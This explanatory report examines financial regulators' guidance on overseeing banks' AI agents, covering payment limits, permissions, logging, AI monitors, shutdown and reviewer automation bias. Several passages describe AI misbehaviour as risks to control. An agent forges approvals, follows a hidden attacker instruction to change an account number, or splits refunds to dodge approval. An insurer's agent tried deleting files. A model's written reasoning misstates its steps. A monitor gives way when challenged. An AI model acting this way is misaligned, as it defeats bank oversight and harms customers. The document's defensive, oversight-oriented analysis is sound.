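The cumulative limit should cover the previous 24 hours rather than the calendar day. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can send £45,000 just before and another £45,000 just after. If the bank counts each recipient separately, a criminal can collect the full £180,000 through four accounts, so the bank also needs a limit on everything the agent sends, and perhaps one that covers several agents together. A limit on speed would help as well. According to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, firms already use the rate at which an agent acts to trigger human intervention. Twenty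 payments in two minutes would stand out even if each were small.

Dual authorisation requires two people to approve the same transaction separately. Banks have long used it for large payments because it makes fraud by one employee harder and gives a second chance to catch an error. It works less well if both people read the same summary written by an agent, because the summary may contain the agent's mistake. The second person would do better to start from the invoice.

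Approvals also need protection. Design Pty, another respondent, pointed out that the draft treated human approval as a control without explaining how a bank creates an approval, keeps evidence of it and verifies it later. This gap matters because if the payment system accepts an agent's note that a manager has approved, a compromised agent can forge the note. An approval should apply only to a particular amount and recipient, or the agent could obtain approval for one account number and then pay another.

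One technical way to do this is to use cryptographically signed mandates, which are digital records that show who authorised something and reveal any later change. Stephen T, who responded as an individual, cited a Google Cloud payment protocol, announced in September 2025, that uses them. Google designed the protocol for commerce that uses AI agents, but a bank could use the same technique for approvals by its own staff.

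### Setting the trigger too low or too high

A low trigger creates a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose an agent prepares 5,000 supplier payments a day, of which 100 exceed £10,000 and 1,500 exceed £1,000. At two minutes each, reviewing the payments above £10,000 takes less than half of one reviewer's day. Reviewing those above £1,000 takes 50 hours, or just over seven reviewers. Suppliers wait longer for their money, and the reviewers spend most of the day on payments that have nothing wrong with them. As they tire, they may give less attention to the few that need it, so a lower trigger can weaken the review of large payments.

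A high trigger saves this work but lets larger mistakes through. A calculation can help a bank choose the trigger. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *p* the chance that a payment goes to the wrong place and the bank loses all of it, and *q* the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake. Reviewing a payment of value *V* is worth the cost when *p* × *q* × *V* is greater than *c*, so the break-even value is *c* ÷ (*p* × *q*).

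If a review costs £2, one payment in 10,000 goes wrong and the reviewer catches every mistake, the break-even value is £20,000. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, it rises to £40,000. Payments to new recipients might go wrong one time in 1,000, which would reduce the break-even value to £2,000 with a perfect reviewer. A sensible bank would therefore require approval above a lower limit for new recipients than for familiar ones.

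The calculation omits harm to suppliers and customers. A delay can hurt a supplier that is short of cash, and a loss of £2,000 may be trivial to the bank but disastrous for a customer. A bank that counted only its own losses would probably set the limit too high. The calculation also needs an estimate of *p*, which is difficult to make for a new agent, and attackers can change *p* overnight.

### Why a model's confidence can mislead

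A bank could avoid some of these difficulties by having the agent ask for help when its confidence score is low, which the FSB gave as one reason for a person to intervene. A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to a result to indicate how likely it is to be correct. It is attractive as a trigger because it is easy to produce and available for every decision.

The score is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model reads documents for a bank, and a reviewer checks every reading that the model scores below 90%. Another 10,000 readings have an average score of 95%, and no one reviews them. If the scores are accurate, about 500 of those readings are wrong. If the model is overconfident and only 85% are right, 1,500 are wrong.

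Some errors also leave the confidence score high. A model that misses the word "quarterly" on a payslip may read every digit correctly and produce a high score. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instruction to change an account number may also give the new number a high score. Neither error would then trigger a request for human approval, even though the bank needs one.

MSP Advisory gave the FSB a composite example, written to illustrate good practice, in which a bank used a language model to draft credit narratives and summaries of regulatory documents. An independent checker found omissions and inconsistencies that the model's own confidence signals had not flagged, and the bank tightened its trigger for human review. Because the example is a composite, it shows how the problem could arise but not how common it is.

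A bank can test the scores before relying on them by taking several thousand past cases with known answers, grouping them by score and counting the errors in each group. If a tenth of the readings with scores around 95% are wrong, the bank can raise the threshold or stop using the score. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Checks that do not depend on the model's own scores are safer. In MSP Advisory's example, the bank also used ordinary software to compare figures with the source documents, which can catch a wrong number even when the model gives it a high score.

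### Moving from one form of oversight to another

A trigger can affect a single decision or change how the bank oversees the whole system. In June the FSB recommended that firms define triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on performance or on requests from users. For example, a bank might let an agent settle small card disputes under human-on-the-loop oversight, but require approval of every case if the error rate exceeds a set level.

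The bank needs a large enough sample to measure the error rate reliably. Suppose the agent normally gets 1% of disputes wrong, and the bank switches to full approval if a weekly sample shows 3% or more. In a sample of 50 cases, two errors are enough to trigger the switch, which will happen by chance in about one week in eleven. In a sample of 500, it takes 15 errors, which would happen by chance in fewer than one week in a thousand. A bank that uses small samples will therefore keep switching when the agent's error rate hasn't risen, and its staff may start to ignore the trigger.

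The bank also needs enough reviewers to handle the extra work. Ten reviewers cannot approve every decision of an agent that makes 200,000 a day. The FSB suggested that a bank could also respond to poor results by limiting a system to lower-risk work until the concern passes. For a busy agent, this will often be the only practical option. The bank should also decide in advance what would justify a return to lighter oversight, because managers with a growing backlog will want to return early.

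### Who should choose the thresholds

The FSB generally preferred firms to set performance thresholds before they see the results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was acceptable. It conceded that setting thresholds in advance might be harder for agents. MSP Advisory objected that firms need advance limits most when they use agents, and noted that a trading desk does not get permission to trade if it cannot state its limits. For the most material uses, it wanted banks to write down an agent's permitted actions, prohibited actions, escalation triggers and hard limits before using it. A bank that could not do this would have to give the agent less important work.

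The FSB had not defined materiality, even though the strength of many controls depends on it. GFMA argued against prescribed thresholds, saying firms are best placed to develop their own. JPMorgan Chase likewise wanted illustrative practices instead of fixed technical requirements, since many ways of governing agents are new and not yet used uniformly.

Ekrem N, an individual respondent, wrote that statements of risk appetite often name no indicator, no trigger point and nobody with the power to act when a firm reaches its limit, and that each tolerance should have all three. For example, a bank that says it has "low tolerance for payment errors" has not told anyone what to do when errors double. Better Markets complained more broadly that the practices were clearly worded but did not make clear what firms should do.

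These positions are less opposed than they look. GFMA is right that one threshold would not suit every bank, because a £10,000 payment is routine at a global bank and may be large for a small lender. But a bank can choose its own threshold and still write it down before the agent starts work, with the name of the person who must act when the agent reaches it. The final guidance partly supports this by asking for clear triggers, but it is voluntary, so a bank that cannot say when its agent must stop may still decide to use the agent.

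## Limits on access, records of actions and ways to stop an agent

An approval trigger is only useful if the bank can tell which agent is acting, see what it has done and stop it. In its June draft, the FSB spread these controls across several sound practices. It put identifiers for agents under human oversight and access rights under cyber security, and gave advice on logs in three places. A bank that assigned each practice to a different department could end up with controls that don't work together.

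In a hypothetical example, a bank uses an agent to handle refund claims from customers who say they were wrongly charged a fee or charged twice by a shop. The agent checks each claim, works out what the bank owes and prepares the refund. It handles 4,000 claims a day and takes about 25 steps on each. Most of the controls in this example come from the June draft.

### An identity and a narrow set of permissions

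The bank first gives the agent its own identifier, as the FSB suggested. If the agent used the login of the employee who set it up, the bank's records would show that employee making thousands of refunds. With a separate identifier, the bank can trace the agent's refunds to it, give it its own permissions and later withdraw them without locking anyone else out.

According to the FSB, some large banks already keep a central inventory of their AI uses, which lists each agent's identifier, components and guardrails, and the tools it can access. Where banks reuse one agent for several jobs, some track the permitted uses and known risks of the agent as well as those of each job. The more mature ones "certify" an agent for use within set boundaries. If the complaints team wanted to use the refund agent, for instance, the inventory would show that the bank had approved it for refunds but not for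 compensation. Banks with less AI often keep their inventories on spreadsheets, which probably works only for a small number of agents.

Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. The FSB applied this to sub-agents too, the helpers an agent passes parts of its work to. The refund agent needs to read card transactions, the list of fees and past refunds, but it does not need to see mortgage applications or change customers' addresses.

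Least privilege matters even for minor tasks. The FSB pointed out that an agent with a task of low materiality can still be high risk if it has access to sensitive data or important systems. An agent that handles £30 refunds could do a lot of damage if it could open and alter every customer's records. Narrow permissions limit that damage whether the cause is a misunderstanding, a software fault or an attack. However, they also make the agent get stuck more often and pass more claims to staff. Managers will then be tempted to widen its access, and they are less likely to remember to narrow it again.

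Fixed permissions are still broader than they need to be. If the bank has five million customers, the refund agent can read all their card transactions at any time, even if only 50 claims are open. The FSB recommended dynamic identity and access management, which grants, changes or withdraws permissions in real time according to context. For human users, the context might be their location or the security of their device. For the refund agent, an open claim is a better test. The agent could read a customer's transactions only while that customer's claim was open, so it could reach the records of 50 customers instead of five million. However, if the access system failed, the agent couldn't work at all. The FSB also described such systems as using AI themselves, so the bank would have to test them too.

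### Contact with payments and other systems

The FSB suggested limiting an agent's contact with other software, data and agents until the firm is confident that the agent can interact with them safely. The refund agent might start with two databases it can read and one queue where it leaves proposed refunds. If the bank then adds connections one at a time, it should have a good idea where to look when something goes wrong.

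The queue keeps the agent out of the payment system. This separation is useful even if no employee has time to check each refund, because a simple program without any AI can inspect the queue. Unlike most payments, a refund should go back to the account the money came from and should never exceed the original charge. The program can enforce both rules on every refund.

A bank can also attach rules to the data. The FSB described labels within the data that show how sensitive it is and what an AI system may do with it. A label might mark a fraud investigator's note as unsuitable for letters to customers. The label works best if the software that sends the letters enforces it, because an agent may misinterpret it.

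### Testing before release

An agent built on a language model may handle the same claim differently on different days. The FSB warned that such an agent could duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or act outside its permitted range. For the refund agent, this could mean paying twice, promising a refund before checking the claim, or opening an unrelated account. The FSB therefore described a firm that tests everything the agent may do, repeats the tests at different times, and has staff try to push the agent into forbidden actions. It also recommended testing how agents behave with each other, before and after release.

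The final guidance describes a life insurer whose agent tried to delete data files during a test, which shows why testing is worthwhile. But a clean result provides limited assurance. Suppose staff run 300 difficult test claims and the agent never breaks a rule. If its true failure rate on such claims were 1%, it would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The bank can therefore be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 1%, and 1% of 4,000 claims a day is 40. To be as confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean tests, and real claims would have to resemble the test claims.

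Testing an agent does not remove the need to limit its permissions. In one of the FSB's examples, a firm starting out with agents kept them away from financial accounts, customers and work that required legal compliance. By that standard, refunds are a poor first task for a bank's agent. A cautious bank might first run a refund agent on last month's claims, without letting it pay anyone, and compare its proposals with what staff paid.

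### A record of each step

Once the agent is working, the bank needs to know how it reached each result. The FSB suggested recording key intermediate steps, including the reasoning at each decision the agent makes alone, the tools and data it uses, and the final outcome. Part of the log for one claim might look like this:

| Time | Source of the entry | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Access system | Refund agent opened the customer's June card transactions |
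| 10:02:14 | Agent's model | Same shop charged £38 twice |
| 10:02:19 | Agent's model | No earlier refund for this charge |
| 10:02:20 | Payment system | Accepted a £38 refund to the original card |
| 10:02:24 | Agent's model | Claim resolved |

The FSB wanted the record of the outcome to include how the agent interpreted success. If the agent also marks claims as resolved when customers stop writing, this record can show the bank a serious misunderstanding that a count of resolved claims would hide.

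A log should also record the version of the model and of its instructions. If wrong refunds begin on Tuesday and someone changed the instructions on Monday night, staff know to check that change first and can restore the old instructions. A bank that buys its agent may not be able to do this itself. In that case, the FSB said, its contract should require the provider to supply timely information and other controls to make up for the lack of access.

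Logs can also show that an agent is exceeding its task. The FSB's examples are an agent that queries databases it does not need and one that reads customer records more broadly than its work requires. To spot this, the bank has to know what the agent normally does. If the refund agent usually opens four records per claim, a claim for which it opens forty is worth checking, though that claim may just be complicated. Comparing each claim with similar ones would produce fewer false alarms than applying a single limit to all claims.

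The refund agent logs 100,000 steps a day, many of them containing customers' data, so the log needs access limits as strict as those on the original records.

### Whether written reasoning is evidence

In the refund log, the access and payment systems record events that they carried out themselves, while the model's entries are text that it generated, just as it generates letters to customers. In the example, the model wrote that there was no earlier refund, but the access system has no record of the agent opening the refund history, so the agent may never have checked.

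The June draft recommended that firms, where appropriate, log a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, to help explain its outputs. MSP Advisory objected that this reasoning is "unverified self-report". It accepted that the text is useful for sorting and investigating cases, but said the text does not prove how a system reached a result or acted on it. It asked the FSB to make this clear in the final report.

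The FSB had already given much the same warning in an annex to the draft. The annex describes a large insurer that uses a language model to help staff process claims and prompts the model to show its steps. The insurer knew of recent research, which the annex does not name, showing that a model may describe steps other than those it used. It therefore gave the tool to only some claims staff, required qualified people to oversee the output before anyone used it, and let none of the output go directly to customers.

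The FSB and MSP Advisory agree about how models behave. The FSB said that recording an agent's process falls short of full explainability, and it never called written reasoning proof. But the warning comes about thirty pages after the recommendation to log reasoning, and a compliance team that reads only the recommendation could easily give the logged reasoning too much weight. MSP Advisory is right that the warning belongs beside the recommendation.

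A bank can investigate the problem with an experiment. Suppose it takes 500 old claims and writes a polite and an angry version of each, keeping the facts the same. The agent grants 310 of the polite claims and 355 of the angry ones. Tone seems to have affected the decisions, though the agent's reasoning mentions only the transactions. The bank should also run the polite versions twice to see how many decisions change when the wording stays the same, because the FSB noted that small changes in wording can significantly alter a language model's output. The experiment reveals a tendency across many claims, but it can't establish why the agent refused a particular customer.

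Written reasoning is still worth keeping. If the agent writes that it will split a refund because the whole amount needs approval, staff should stop it at once, whether or not the sentence accurately describes how the agent works. Reassuring text deserves much less weight. In MSP Advisory's composite example of credit narratives, the model's written reasoning didn't reveal the errors that its confidence signals had also missed.

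MSP Advisory proposed a stricter test of a bank's records for the most material uses. The records should be made at the time of the event, show who did what and reveal any later alteration. An independent examiner should also be able to reconstruct the limits the bank set, the checks it made and the risks it accepted, without help from the people who made those decisions. For the refund agent, this means keeping the log where the agent can't edit it. A bank that fails the test may have to rely on the agent's own explanation when a customer disputes a refund.

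### Monitoring by another AI system

A bank whose AI agents take 100,000 steps a day would need about 40 full-time employees to read them all at ten seconds each, so it may need the kind of AI monitoring that the FSB suggested.

A monitoring system can narrow down the claims that staff need to examine. Suppose the agent mishandles 20 of its 4,000 daily claims. A system that reads every log catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, or about 80 claims. Staff then examine about 98 claims, of which nearly one in five has a real problem. The system can also check claims before the bank sends the money, if the bank accepts a short delay on each refund.

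The two claims the monitor misses each day may always contain the same kind of error, such as refunds in a foreign currency, which the monitor misreads just as the agent does. If the misses were random, the monitor would eventually catch most errors of every kind. MSP Advisory's advice to use a different family of models for the monitor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The bank can also have staff read 100 random claims a day. If two of the 4,000 daily claims contain the error the monitor misses, staff will find one about every 20 working days, which is slow but better than waiting for a customer to notice.

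MSP Advisory was also concerned that a monitor may drop a correct judgment when someone disputes it. It cited 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues, which found that AI assistants may match a user's beliefs instead of answering truthfully. A monitor with this weakness might correctly flag a refund, then withdraw the objection when an employee insists that the refund is fine. The research concerned assistants in conversation, not monitors in banks, and models have changed a great deal since 2023. Still, a bank can easily run the test MSP Advisory wanted, which is to challenge the monitor on cases where it was right and count how often it changes its answer.

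The monitor's access should be limited too. It should be able to read the refund agent's logs and pause the agent's payments, but it has no reason to make payments itself. The bank should use simple rules for as many checks as possible. Ordinary software can check that a refund does not exceed the original charge, and the bank can use the AI monitor for questions that need judgement, such as whether the customer's letter supports the claim.

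### Full shutdown or gradual return to staff

The choice between a complete shutdown and a gradual one matters because the bank still owes customers refunds while the agent is off. The table assumes 20 trained employees working seven-hour days, who need two minutes to approve a prepared refund, five to decide a claim from documents the agent has gathered, and ten to handle a claim entirely by hand.

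| Stage | What the agent still does | Claims staff can finish in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every refund | Prepares refunds | 4,200 |
| Gathering only | Collects transactions and past refunds | 1,680 |
| Full shutdown | Nothing | 840 |

At 4,000 new claims a day, staff can only just keep up during the first stage of a gradual withdrawal. After a full shutdown, the backlog grows by more than 3,000 claims a day. Gradual withdrawal is therefore the better response when the bank knows what is wrong and can contain it, for example when the agent misjudges one type of fee.

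Full shutdown is right when staff don't know what is wrong, or when the agent is altering data or opening records it has no reason to see. A partial stop that let the agent keep gathering documents would not remove the danger, because it would still have access to customers' records. A false alarm would leave the bank with a day's backlog, which is unpleasant but recoverable.

The bank should apply any stop, partial or complete, outside the agent, as with a payment limit. If the bank withdraws the agent's permissions, the access and payment systems reject the agent's requests, whatever it does next. The bank also has to withdraw the permissions of any sub-agents and hold the refunds still in the queue. This is much easier if each agent has had its own identifier from the start.

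Trading firms offer a precedent for stopping an agent. A firm that stops a trading program can block new orders and cancel those not yet filled. It may be left with unwanted shares, but it can count them and sell them, perhaps at a loss. A refund agent's work is harder to stop cleanly because each claim involves several systems, and the bank cannot sell a mistaken refund as a trading firm can sell shares.

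### Half-finished refunds and actions that nobody can undo

Suppose the agent marks a claim as approved, sends the payment, records the payment in the claim file and then writes to the customer. If the bank stops it after the first step, the claim looks settled but the customer hasn't been paid. If the bank stops it after the second, the file doesn't show the payment, and the employee who takes over may pay again. Perhaps only three or four of the 50 open claims are partly processed like this, but staff don't know which ones.

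A unique reference number for each refund addresses the most serious problem, paying a refund twice, because the payment system can reject a second refund with the same number. After stopping the agent, staff can compare the claim files with the payment system's records and correct any discrepancies. When the problem is not urgent, the bank can also stop giving the agent new claims and let it finish the ones it has.

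The bank can't correct some actions after it stops an agent, but it can delay them so that staff have time to catch mistakes. If an agent prepares 500 refunds an hour and staff notice at 10:30 a fault that began at 10:00, the fault affects 250 refunds. Staff can cancel all 250 if the bank releases each refund an hour after the agent prepares it. Most customers would hardly notice the wait. The agent can also mark a file for deletion and leave a person to delete it the following week. The bank can't undo the disclosure once a customer has read a letter containing someone else's data, so it needs to check letters before sending them.

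The bank should rehearse stopping an agent and taking over its work before it has to. For important uses of AI from third-party providers, the FSB recommended exit plans that might include continuing the service by hand. The same plan would work for a stopped agent, provided that staff still know how to do the work. The FSB also encouraged scenario tests and described a library of scenarios kept by a British group of authorities and firms. The group added AI scenarios in 2026, including one in which criminals use AI to create staff accounts at a financial institution and commit theft and fraud from them. A simpler rehearsal would be to switch off the refund agent on a normal working day, count the half-finished refunds and time how long staff take to resume the work.

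Restarting the agent requires similar care. The bank can restore earlier instructions if it kept them, but the FSB cautioned that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible with some AI systems. A sensible restart would let the agent gather documents first, then prepare refunds for approval, and only later pay small ones by itself.

The FSB treated retirement as a separate stage, in which a firm deals with a system's remaining data and access. When the bank replaces the refund agent, it withdraws the permissions of the agent and its sub-agents, and deletes any stored notes it no longer needs. It keeps the logs, because a customer may dispute a refused refund months later.

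## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

An approval trigger sends a case to a person, but it prevents harm only if that person notices what is wrong. In the June draft, the FSB listed several misconceptions about AI, including that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" and that AI systems nearly always produce correct output. The two are connected, because a reviewer who expects the system to be right has little reason to check its output carefully.

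The FSB wanted reviewers to have ability, authority and incentive, but any of the three can be missing. A credit officer may be free to refuse a loan but see only the agent's summary, without the payslip that would reveal a mistake. A junior employee may spot a suspicious payment but not dare to hold it, because the client is important and a manager wants it sent. If a bank judges reviewers by how many cases they finish, they have a reason to approve, since approving takes one click and rejecting means writing an explanation.

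Some errors are hard for even a capable reviewer to see. In its consultation response, the AI Standards Lab said that language models tend to give too little weight to information in the middle of a long document. A model summarising a credit file could miss a broken loan condition halfway through and still produce a fluent, confident summary, giving a reviewer who reads only the summary no reason to question it. The group relied on research from 2023, so a bank should check whether its current model still does this, for instance by moving the same sentence to different places in a file.

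### How a recommendation changes a person's judgement

Researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, well before banks had AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews some of this work. In one experiment, people who saw a risk score anchored on it and did not make more accurate decisions, and under some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system, so their expertise did not fully protect them.

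People do not always keep following a system. A 2018 study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier habits. A bank that measures its reviewers only in the first month may therefore misjudge how they will behave a year later.

The European Union's AI Act tries to address automation bias by requiring people who oversee certain systems to remain aware of it. A larger experiment in lending and hiring suggests that a warning may not be enough.

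### The European Commission's experiment with bankers and recruiters

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money (€4.30), invested it for a return of 300 units, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. For both lending and hiring, a "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender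 and nationality, and a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had recommendations from the fair AI, and 477 had them from the generic AI. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers told the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose performed well.

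The professionals who received AI recommendations had the authority to reject them, a financial incentive to choose well, and an explanation of what the AI preferred. They still followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, and turned into discrimination against women among those who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

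Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants seem to have given the AI too little weight to benefit from its predictions, though its bias toward men still influenced their choices.

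Frequent disagreement with an AI system therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful. A reviewer is useful only if they reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and these professionals rejected many recommendations from both systems.

The experiment's conditions differ from those at a bank that uses agents. It measured discrimination and earnings, whereas a misread payslip has a right answer that a reviewer can look up. Participants earned money for picking good performers, not for preventing discrimination. They made only 12 choices each and had little time to get tired, so the experiment cannot show how well a reviewer performs after 200 cases. The models may also have been less accurate than they appeared, because the researchers did not set aside data for a final test.

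The largest difference between the experiment and overseeing an agent is that participants received a recommendation and made the decision themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the models of human oversight it compares all assume a system that passes its output to a person. Someone who approves an agent's action often sees one step in a long chain, after the agent has chosen which documents to collect and how to describe them. This probably makes errors harder to catch, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

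### How many errors get through

A simple calculation shows why the reviewers' performance matters so much:

share of errors caught = share of errors sent to review × share of those that reviewers detect

Suppose a bank's agents make 2,000 errors a day. The approval triggers send half of them to human reviewers, who catch 60% of those. Reviewers therefore catch 600 errors, or 30% of the total, and the other 1,400 take effect. Reviewers missed 400 of those and never saw the other 1,000.

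| Situation | Errors sent to review | Share detected | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 1,400 |
| Better reviewers | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 1,100 |
| Better triggers | 1,800 | 60% | 1,080 | 920 |
| Better reviewers and triggers | 1,800 | 90% | 1,620 | 380 |
| More cases for the same reviewers | 1,600 | 35% | 560 | 1,440 |

The share caught cannot exceed the smaller of the two factors. Even perfect reviewers would miss the 1,000 errors that nobody sent them, and a bank that wants to catch 90% of all errors needs about 95% on both factors (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). The last row is a hypothetical case in which a bank lowers its triggers without hiring anyone, and its overloaded reviewers catch fewer errors.

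The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers add. Suppose the 1,000 errors sent to review arrive among 20,000 cases, so 19,000 of the cases are correct. If reviewers wrongly reverse 2% of the correct ones, they create 380 new errors. The bank then has 1,780 errors a day instead of 2,000, a reduction of 220 even though reviewers caught 600. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made a similar mistake when they lost money by departing from the AI's advice.

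Some errors also matter more than others. Catching 600 spelling mistakes in letters to customers matters less than catching one large payment to a criminal. A bank should do the calculation separately for each serious type of error, because reviewers can do well on average and still miss almost every error of one type.

### Why a high approval rate can mislead

A bank can usually count the errors its reviewers report, but not the ones they miss, so it may be tempted to judge reviewers by their approval rate instead. In June the FSB suggested investigating what it called rubber-stamping, where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged.

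The approval rate is worth checking, but alone it shows little about whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose two banks each review 10,000 decisions and approve 99% of them. At the first bank, the agent made 100 errors and the reviewers caught them all. At the second, the agent made 500 errors and the reviewers caught 100, so 400 wrong decisions took effect. If the second bank's manager demanded more rejections, the reviewers could comply by rejecting correct decisions.

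To tell the two situations apart, a bank needs some cases where it already knows the answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that showing in a legal setting that a system wrongly swayed a reviewer requires first knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove automation bias.

Reviewers may not find out whether a decision was right until much later, if ever. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a system that scores recorded job interviews, and lists the later job performance of the people hired as one outcome. A lender likewise has to wait to see whether borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. People may also disagree about what counts as fair. If a bank buys a credit model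 from a company that defines fairness differently, the bank's reviewers need to know which definition to apply.

It is easier to measure how many factual errors reviewers catch. A bank can plant cases with known mistakes among the real ones, such as a payslip on which the agent has missed the word "quarterly", and count how many the reviewers find. In the two-bank example, the second bank's reviewers would find only about 10 of 50 planted errors. The bank could then estimate that the 100 errors they reported were about a fifth of the total. It would have to ensure that no planted error led to a real payment.

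Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how many the reviewers catch. If they find 30 out of 50, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. If they find 240 out of 400, the range narrows to about 55% to 65%. The planted errors should also resemble the ones the agent makes, because reviewers who easily find a missing digit may still miss a payment to the wrong supplier.

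Asking reviewers whether they like a system can't replace this test. At the regional bank whose tool extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, according to the FSB. These ratings suggest the tool is useful, but they don't measure how often approvers noticed the wrong figures.

### Officials' doubts about human-in-the-loop oversight

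The officials who preferred overall accountability to human-in-the-loop oversight objected to its cost, but Alexander reported that they also warned in May 2026 that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process in which they use the technology, as firms did before they adopted it. One version of Alexander's article attributes these views to executives at the Bank of England and the FSB, while another names IOSCO, the securities regulators' organisation, instead of the FSB, so it is unclear whether anyone at the FSB expressed them.

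Industry participants at the Bank of England's roundtables in February raised similar doubts, saying that the rise of agentic AI challenged the concept of a human in the loop (Bank of England, 2026). The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' view that keeping a person in the loop may become increasingly strained as firms adopt agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech the Bank published on 30 June, Sarah Breeden (2026) called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, and said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed, according to an extract quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon.

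The calculation above supports the officials. In the example, 1,000 of the 1,400 uncaught errors never reach a reviewer, so those 1,000 would remain even if reviewers caught every error sent to them. Someone responsible for the whole process has a reason to ask why the agent makes 2,000 errors a day, and correcting one unclear instruction might prevent more errors than a team of reviewers could catch.

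An executive who is accountable for an agent's work still needs to know how often it fails. For many kinds of failure, the bank finds out by having people check a sample of outputs. If nobody does, the executive learns about mistakes from customers. Accountability mainly provides the incentive in the FSB's test, and reviewers still need the ability to spot a mistake and the authority to act on it.

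The October guidance only partly addresses the doubts. By asking for risk-based approval triggers, the FSB accepted that people cannot check everything. In June it had said that firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring, so its position was never far from that of the officials. However, the oversight changes that The Express Tribune reports concern how intensively people should watch an agent and when it must ask for their approval. A well-chosen trigger sends a larger share of errors to review but doesn't help reviewers detect them. A bank could also take "more intensive" oversight to mean more approvals, the control the officials considered inadequate. Its effort would be better spent finding out what its present reviewers miss.

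### Staff who lose the skills to take over

Reviewers' skills can also decline. DIGIT reports that the final guidance lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI. During the consultation, the AI Standards Lab had argued that using AI may erode people's ability to review it and their ability to keep a service running by hand, which a bank's exit plans may depend on.

Its main evidence came from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at several centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can become cancer. When the doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was 28.4% before it was introduced and 22.4% after three months of routine use.

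The study was observational, so something other than the AI, such as a change in the patients or the doctors' workload, may explain part of the fall. Searching a video image is also a different skill from checking a loan file. But the result is relevant to banks because the doctors were experienced and the fall appeared within months, which suggests that even staff who did a job for ten years may not easily return to it.

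The group also cited a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output. This is consistent with trust reducing scrutiny, but people who think less critically may also be quicker to trust AI, and the survey cannot establish which causes which. In another study, people who had written with help from a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, and still showed signs of underengagement when they later worked without it. That study measured brain activity during writing, so it is fairly indirect evidence about how well someone checks a payment.

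Even a modest loss of skill would matter in an emergency. In the refund example, 20 employees could finish 840 claims a day during a full shutdown of the agent, at ten minutes per claim. If they were out of practice and needed fifteen minutes, they would finish 560. The backlog would grow by 3,440 claims a day instead of 3,160, and some of their decisions would probably be worse.

The AI Standards Lab proposed that banks periodically test how staff perform without AI, much as they monitor a model's performance. It also wanted banks whose continuity plans rely on manual work to show that staff can still do that work. Both are practical, and a bank could combine them with the rehearsals in which it switches an agent off.

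A test will not make up for experience that staff never had. The group warned that if AI takes over the repetitive analysis that junior employees learn from, banks may later lack senior people who can review it. A bank could have trainees prepare some loan files from scratch, though this would reduce the saving that justified using the agent. Banks do not need to preserve every old skill. Staff who check an agent's interest calculations need to recognise an implausible result, but do not need to do thousands of calculations by hand.

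### Whether the FSB's remedies would work

In June, the FSB suggested several ways to improve review, including performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions, to prevent automation bias. The idea is reasonable, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment gives little support to incentives alone, because participants were paid for results and still chose worse than the AI. However, that payment did not reward the quality of their decisions directly, and nobody told them during the task which choices had been right. A reward might work better if reviewers learned about their mistakes soon afterwards. It should also count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, since a bonus for each rejection would encourage reviewers to reject correct decisions. A bank can base the reward fairly on planted cases, as long as they include correct decisions as well as errors.

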